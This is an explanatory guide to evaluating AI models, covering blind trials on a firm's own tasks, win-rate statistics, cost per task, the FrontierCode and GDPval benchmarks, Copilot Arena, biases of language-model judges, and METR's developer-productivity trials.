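Suppose a consultancy wants a model to summarise client interviews. A fair trial takes eight steps:

1. **Sample real tasks.** Draw them at random from recent work. The tasks people remember tend to be unusually hard.
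2. **Write the pass criteria first.** "Lists every decision the client made and invents none" is a usable criterion, while "well written" is too vague. Reviewers who set the standard after reading the outputs may fit it to the one they like.
3. **Fix the tools and budget.** Each model gets the same files, instructions and time limit.
4. **Hide the model names.** Rename the files and delete any line in which a model identifies itself.
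5. **Randomise the order** in which reviewers see the two outputs.
6. **Record the cost of each task**, including failed attempts.
7. **Time the people.** The study *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a suitably broad count for experts working with AI, which covers setup, prompting, monitoring, waiting, review and correction.
8. **Repeat the trial when a model is updated.** Keep some tasks unused for this purpose, and run the old version on them too if it is still available.

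The sixth step matters because price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra used only a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the cost per task was about the same. On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra didn't save enough tokens to offset its higher price.

### Sixty wins out of 100

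Suppose the consultancy's reviewers compare models A and B on 100 tasks and prefer A's summary on 60. A quick way to find the 95% range for A's true win rate is to add two wins and two losses, which gives 62 out of 104, or 59.6%. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.596 × 0.404/104), or 9.4 points, so the true rate is roughly between 50% and 69%. A is probably better at this work, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

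The firm would need about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of confirming a true win rate of 60%. In a trial of only 20 tasks, a model has to win at least 15 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so small trials detect only large differences.

The win rate also doesn't show how much the better summary is worth. For that, the firm needs the costs and times it recorded:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
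| Blind comparisons won | 60 | 40 |
| Price per task | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking and correcting | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total cost if staff time costs $60 an hour | $11.50 | $10.50 |
| Total cost if staff time costs $180 an hour | $29.50 | $30.50 |

A saves one minute for an extra $2, so it pays off only if staff time costs more than $120 an hour. The firm should therefore prefer B if junior staff check the summaries and A if partners do. If A's summaries were longer and took 12 minutes to check, B would be cheaper at any wage, even if reviewers still liked A's better.

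If the difference in checking time has a standard deviation of 8 minutes across tasks, its average over 100 tasks has a standard error of 0.8 minutes, so the one-minute saving could easily be due to chance.

Rare, expensive mistakes can outweigh all these costs. If a model makes no serious mistakes in 100 tasks, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%. At $1,000 per mistake, that could add as much as $30 per task, more than twice either model's total cost at the lower wage. A trial of this size therefore can't justify ending human checks where mistakes are costly.

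### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge the change?

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a much larger trial of this kind for programming. More than 20 open-source maintainers turned work on their own projects into tasks and wrote the criteria for accepting a solution. They spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how FrontierCode grades solutions. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker, a criterion that a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability. Automatic tests check whether the code works, a program checks that the change stays within set limits, and a language model reviews the code's quality. The grading program also runs the agent's own tests on the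 unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the bug.

Fixed tests can reject a good solution because it gives a function a different name from the one they expect, a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode therefore uses a language model to adapt some tests to the solution. In their announcement, Lu and colleagues report that their grading makes 81% fewer errors than grading in other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in it they apply that figure only to wrongly accepted solutions and compare only with SWE-Bench Pro.

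One task shows how strict the criteria can be. It requires a project to print all its warnings through a single function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, parts of the same warning would end up in different places. The task's author had made this inconsistency a blocker. Another maintainer might have accepted the code with a comment, so a FrontierCode score depends partly on individual experts' standards.

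Version 2.0 has larger tasks and tests thoroughness more heavily. For example, a prompt may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another, and the agent should fix both. The table gives each model's score at its best reasoning effort.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
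| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much better, with 28 points between first and last instead of 11. It still can't rank the top two, because Opus leads Astra by only 2.7 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 132 tasks, so the standard error of that gap is up to 6 points. Opus's 17-point lead over Grok is almost three standard errors. In November, Anthropic reported a higher score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

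Cognition has a conflict of interest because it also develops SWE-2, a coding model trained from Kimi K3. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the model by citing its score of 50.0% on version 1.1, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score at 64% lower cost. Cognition knows exactly what its own test rewards, and outsiders can't inspect the private tasks. On version 2.0, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of these eight models. But Cognition published that result itself. SWE-2 also kept its lead of about 6 points over Kimi K3, which suggests that its training did more than fit the old version.

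No maintainer reads the solutions that FrontierCode scores, so the benchmark only predicts what a maintainer would do. In a study by METR (2026), maintainers did read the code, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. FrontierCode doesn't give them that chance either, so a fault that takes a minute to fix can make a model fail the whole task. In a private trial, the same fault would add one minute to the correction time.

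### GDPval: experts compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of jobs. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to build 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. In one of the 220 public tasks, a sound technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which.

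The models' identities were not fully hidden, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because they didn't want to alter the work.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025. Experts rated its work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, so a user who needs correct figures in plain text might have ranked GPT-5 higher.

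Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether the models would save time. In the simplest case, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the model's work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, w is the model's win rate against professionals, and H is the time a professional needs for the task. R averaged 109 minutes and H averaged 404 minutes.

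| Model | Win rate | Speed of the model alone, compared with an expert | Speed after review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5's expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes. GPT-4o worked fastest, but an expert who tried it first would need about 464 minutes, an hour more than without it. Under this formula, a model saves time only if its win rate exceeds (M + R)/H, about 28% here. Halving the review time would help as much as raising the win rate by 13 points, so a model whose work is easy to check can save more time even if it wins less often.

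The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that the expert discards everything that doesn't beat a professional's work. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing entries, they most often rated them acceptable but worse than the professional's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic". The formula also leaves out the damage a catastrophic answer could do, which makes it too optimistic in that respect.

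GDPval's instructions are also more complete than most real requests, and the test doesn't allow clarifying questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, too few to choose a model for accountants or nurses. Kan and colleagues, who run a rival benchmark, object that OpenAI chose fields by their share of GDP instead of by where frontier models matter most. That objection matters little to someone who works in one of GDPval's 44 occupations.

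The greatest obstacle is the amount of expert time that grading takes. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, at an average of over an hour each. This may be why expert-graded results for newer models are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores from a version graded by language models, and EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

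### Copilot Arena: votes inside a code editor

Collecting judgements from people who are already doing the work is cheaper. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor VS Code that shows a programmer two suggested continuations of the code, one above the other. The programmer presses one key to accept the top suggestion or another to accept the bottom one, and the choice counts as a vote. The order is random, and both suggestions appear only when the slower one is ready, so a faster model gains no advantage.

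Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models from 2024. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and at most 0.1 with three coding benchmarks. With ten models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to pass the usual significance test, so even the 0.62 could be due to chance. The study shows that benchmark rankings can differ from rankings based on real use, but it doesn't establish by how much.

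Chi and colleagues found that 28 of the 90 win rates between pairs of models changed substantially when the work switched from algorithm problems to websites or servers, but only 6 did when the language switched from Python to another. A company planning a trial should therefore get the mix of tasks in its sample right before it worries about the mix of languages.

Users voted a median of 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared, so their votes show which code looked right at the time but not whether it was still in use a week later. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring how much accepted code programmers keep. Their design also hides differences in speed between models, which matter in daily use. The longer users had to wait, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion.

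### Using a language model as judge

A language model used as a judge can compare thousands of outputs for far less than experts would cost. Its judgements are most reliable when the criteria are specific and it can check them in the work itself, such as whether a report states the correct total. Its judgements of overall quality are less reliable.

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A grader choosing between win and loss at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the automatic grader achieved only about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. It agreed with experts less on work by the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Agreement was highest on weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's.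 A model judge is therefore least reliable for comparing the best models, which is the comparison users most need it to make.

The order and length of answers can also sway judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases when the order of two similar answers was swapped. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred answers padded with repetition more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Current judges may do better, but it is easy to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes.

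Testers can reduce favouritism by using judge models from several companies. For its office-work test AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This spreads any favouritism across three developers, but models from other companies still have no judge from their own developer. A panel also can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

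The judges that apply AA-Briefcase's pass-or-fail criteria receive the submitted work but not the source files it cites, so they can't check its facts, and an invented figure with a plausible citation could pass. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, compares the work with its source documents and gives no credit if the work contains a significant fabrication.

The model-judged version of GDPval had no clear leader in late November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gave Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1,866, Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are tied even before allowing for the judges' biases.

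Anyone using a model as judge should first have people mark a sample without seeing its verdicts. The rate of agreement alone isn't enough to show whether the judge is fair, as these invented results for 100 pairs of outputs show:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people | 80 | 80 |
| Prefers model A where people prefer B | 10 | 15 |
| Prefers model B where people prefer A | 10 | 5 |
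| Error in A's win rate | None | 10 points too high |

Both judges agree with people 80% of the time, but the second one favours A. An unbiased judge would make errors at least this lopsided only about 4% of the time. Two people should also mark some of the same pairs, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. The check needs repeating whenever the judge or the models change.

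### Whether users can tell what helps them

Asking people which model helps them most is easier than timing them, but people can badly misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Chance decided whether they could use AI on each task. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were equivalent to these times:

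| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%, but even the low end contradicts what the developers believed.

METR began a follow-up later that year with newer tools and more developers. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable and said in February 2026 that it would change the design. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the follow-up underestimated the benefit.

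The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current models. The gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and what was measured is more relevant to choosing a model, although both trials compared work with and without AI, not one model with another. Developers who can't tell whether AI made them faster or slower may also fail to notice which of two models saves more time.

A user can run a small version of the trial by tossing a coin before each task to choose the model, then recording the total time the task takes. But if task times typically vary by a factor of two, 20 tasks per model would reveal only differences of about 50% or more. Giving both models the same tasks, as in the consultancy's trial, lets the user detect smaller differences but takes more work.

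### What usage figures can show

Developers often cite heavy use as evidence that a model is useful. OpenAI reports that its researchers generated more than twice as many tokens per day while testing GPT-5.6 as they ever had with GPT-5.5. It acknowledges that such figures alone don't measure research progress.

Token counts are a poor measure of popularity, because they rise when a model writes more to do the same job. GPT-6 Astra uses a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would look less popular even if people gave it twice as many tasks. Counting completed tasks avoids this problem, but price still affects the count, because people may send routine work to a cheap model and save the better one for difficult jobs.

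Defaults can have an even larger effect. When GPT-5.6 launched, free users of OpenAI's work and coding products got the mid-priced Terra model, while most paying users could choose among three models. Terra's share of use therefore depends partly on how many people don't pay. Suppose model A is the default, 80% of users never change it, and 60% of the rest choose model B. A has 88% of the users, even though most of those who made a choice preferred B.

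Retention, the share of users who stay with a model, has similar problems. People may stay because the model performs well, because they have saved instructions that work with it, or because their employer has signed a contract. A company can learn more by randomly assigning new staff model A or model B as their default and letting them switch freely after trying both. If 30% of those who started with A move to B and only 10% move the other way, habit can't explain the difference. If staff pay nothing for either model, price won't influence their choice.

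### What each kind of tester can afford

| Method | Single user | Company | Public tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trial on own tasks | About 20 tasks | 100 to 200 tasks | Needs tasks from many users |
| Model as judge | Rarely worth setting up | Yes, after checking about 100 pairs by hand | Yes, with a panel and published checks |
| Experts grade finished work | No | For one or two occupations | About 2,000 hours per model at GDPval's scale |
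| Randomised timing | Only a rough version | Yes, with enough staff and tasks | Yes, but recruitment is hard |
| Usage data | No | Its own records | Only if a provider shares them |

If each output takes ten minutes to check, checking both outputs in 200 comparisons takes a company about 67 hours. That is worthwhile for a model that hundreds of employees will use, but not for one that a small team needs for a month. A public tester can justify much more work because many readers will use the results, though preparing FrontierCode's tasks at 40 hours each takes more than 5,000 hours before any model is tested.

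A user working alone can't blind a trial perfectly, but a friend or a short script can rename the files and shuffle the order. If 20 tasks produce no clear winner, the cheaper model is a sensible choice, because a longer trial would probably take more time than the better model would save.
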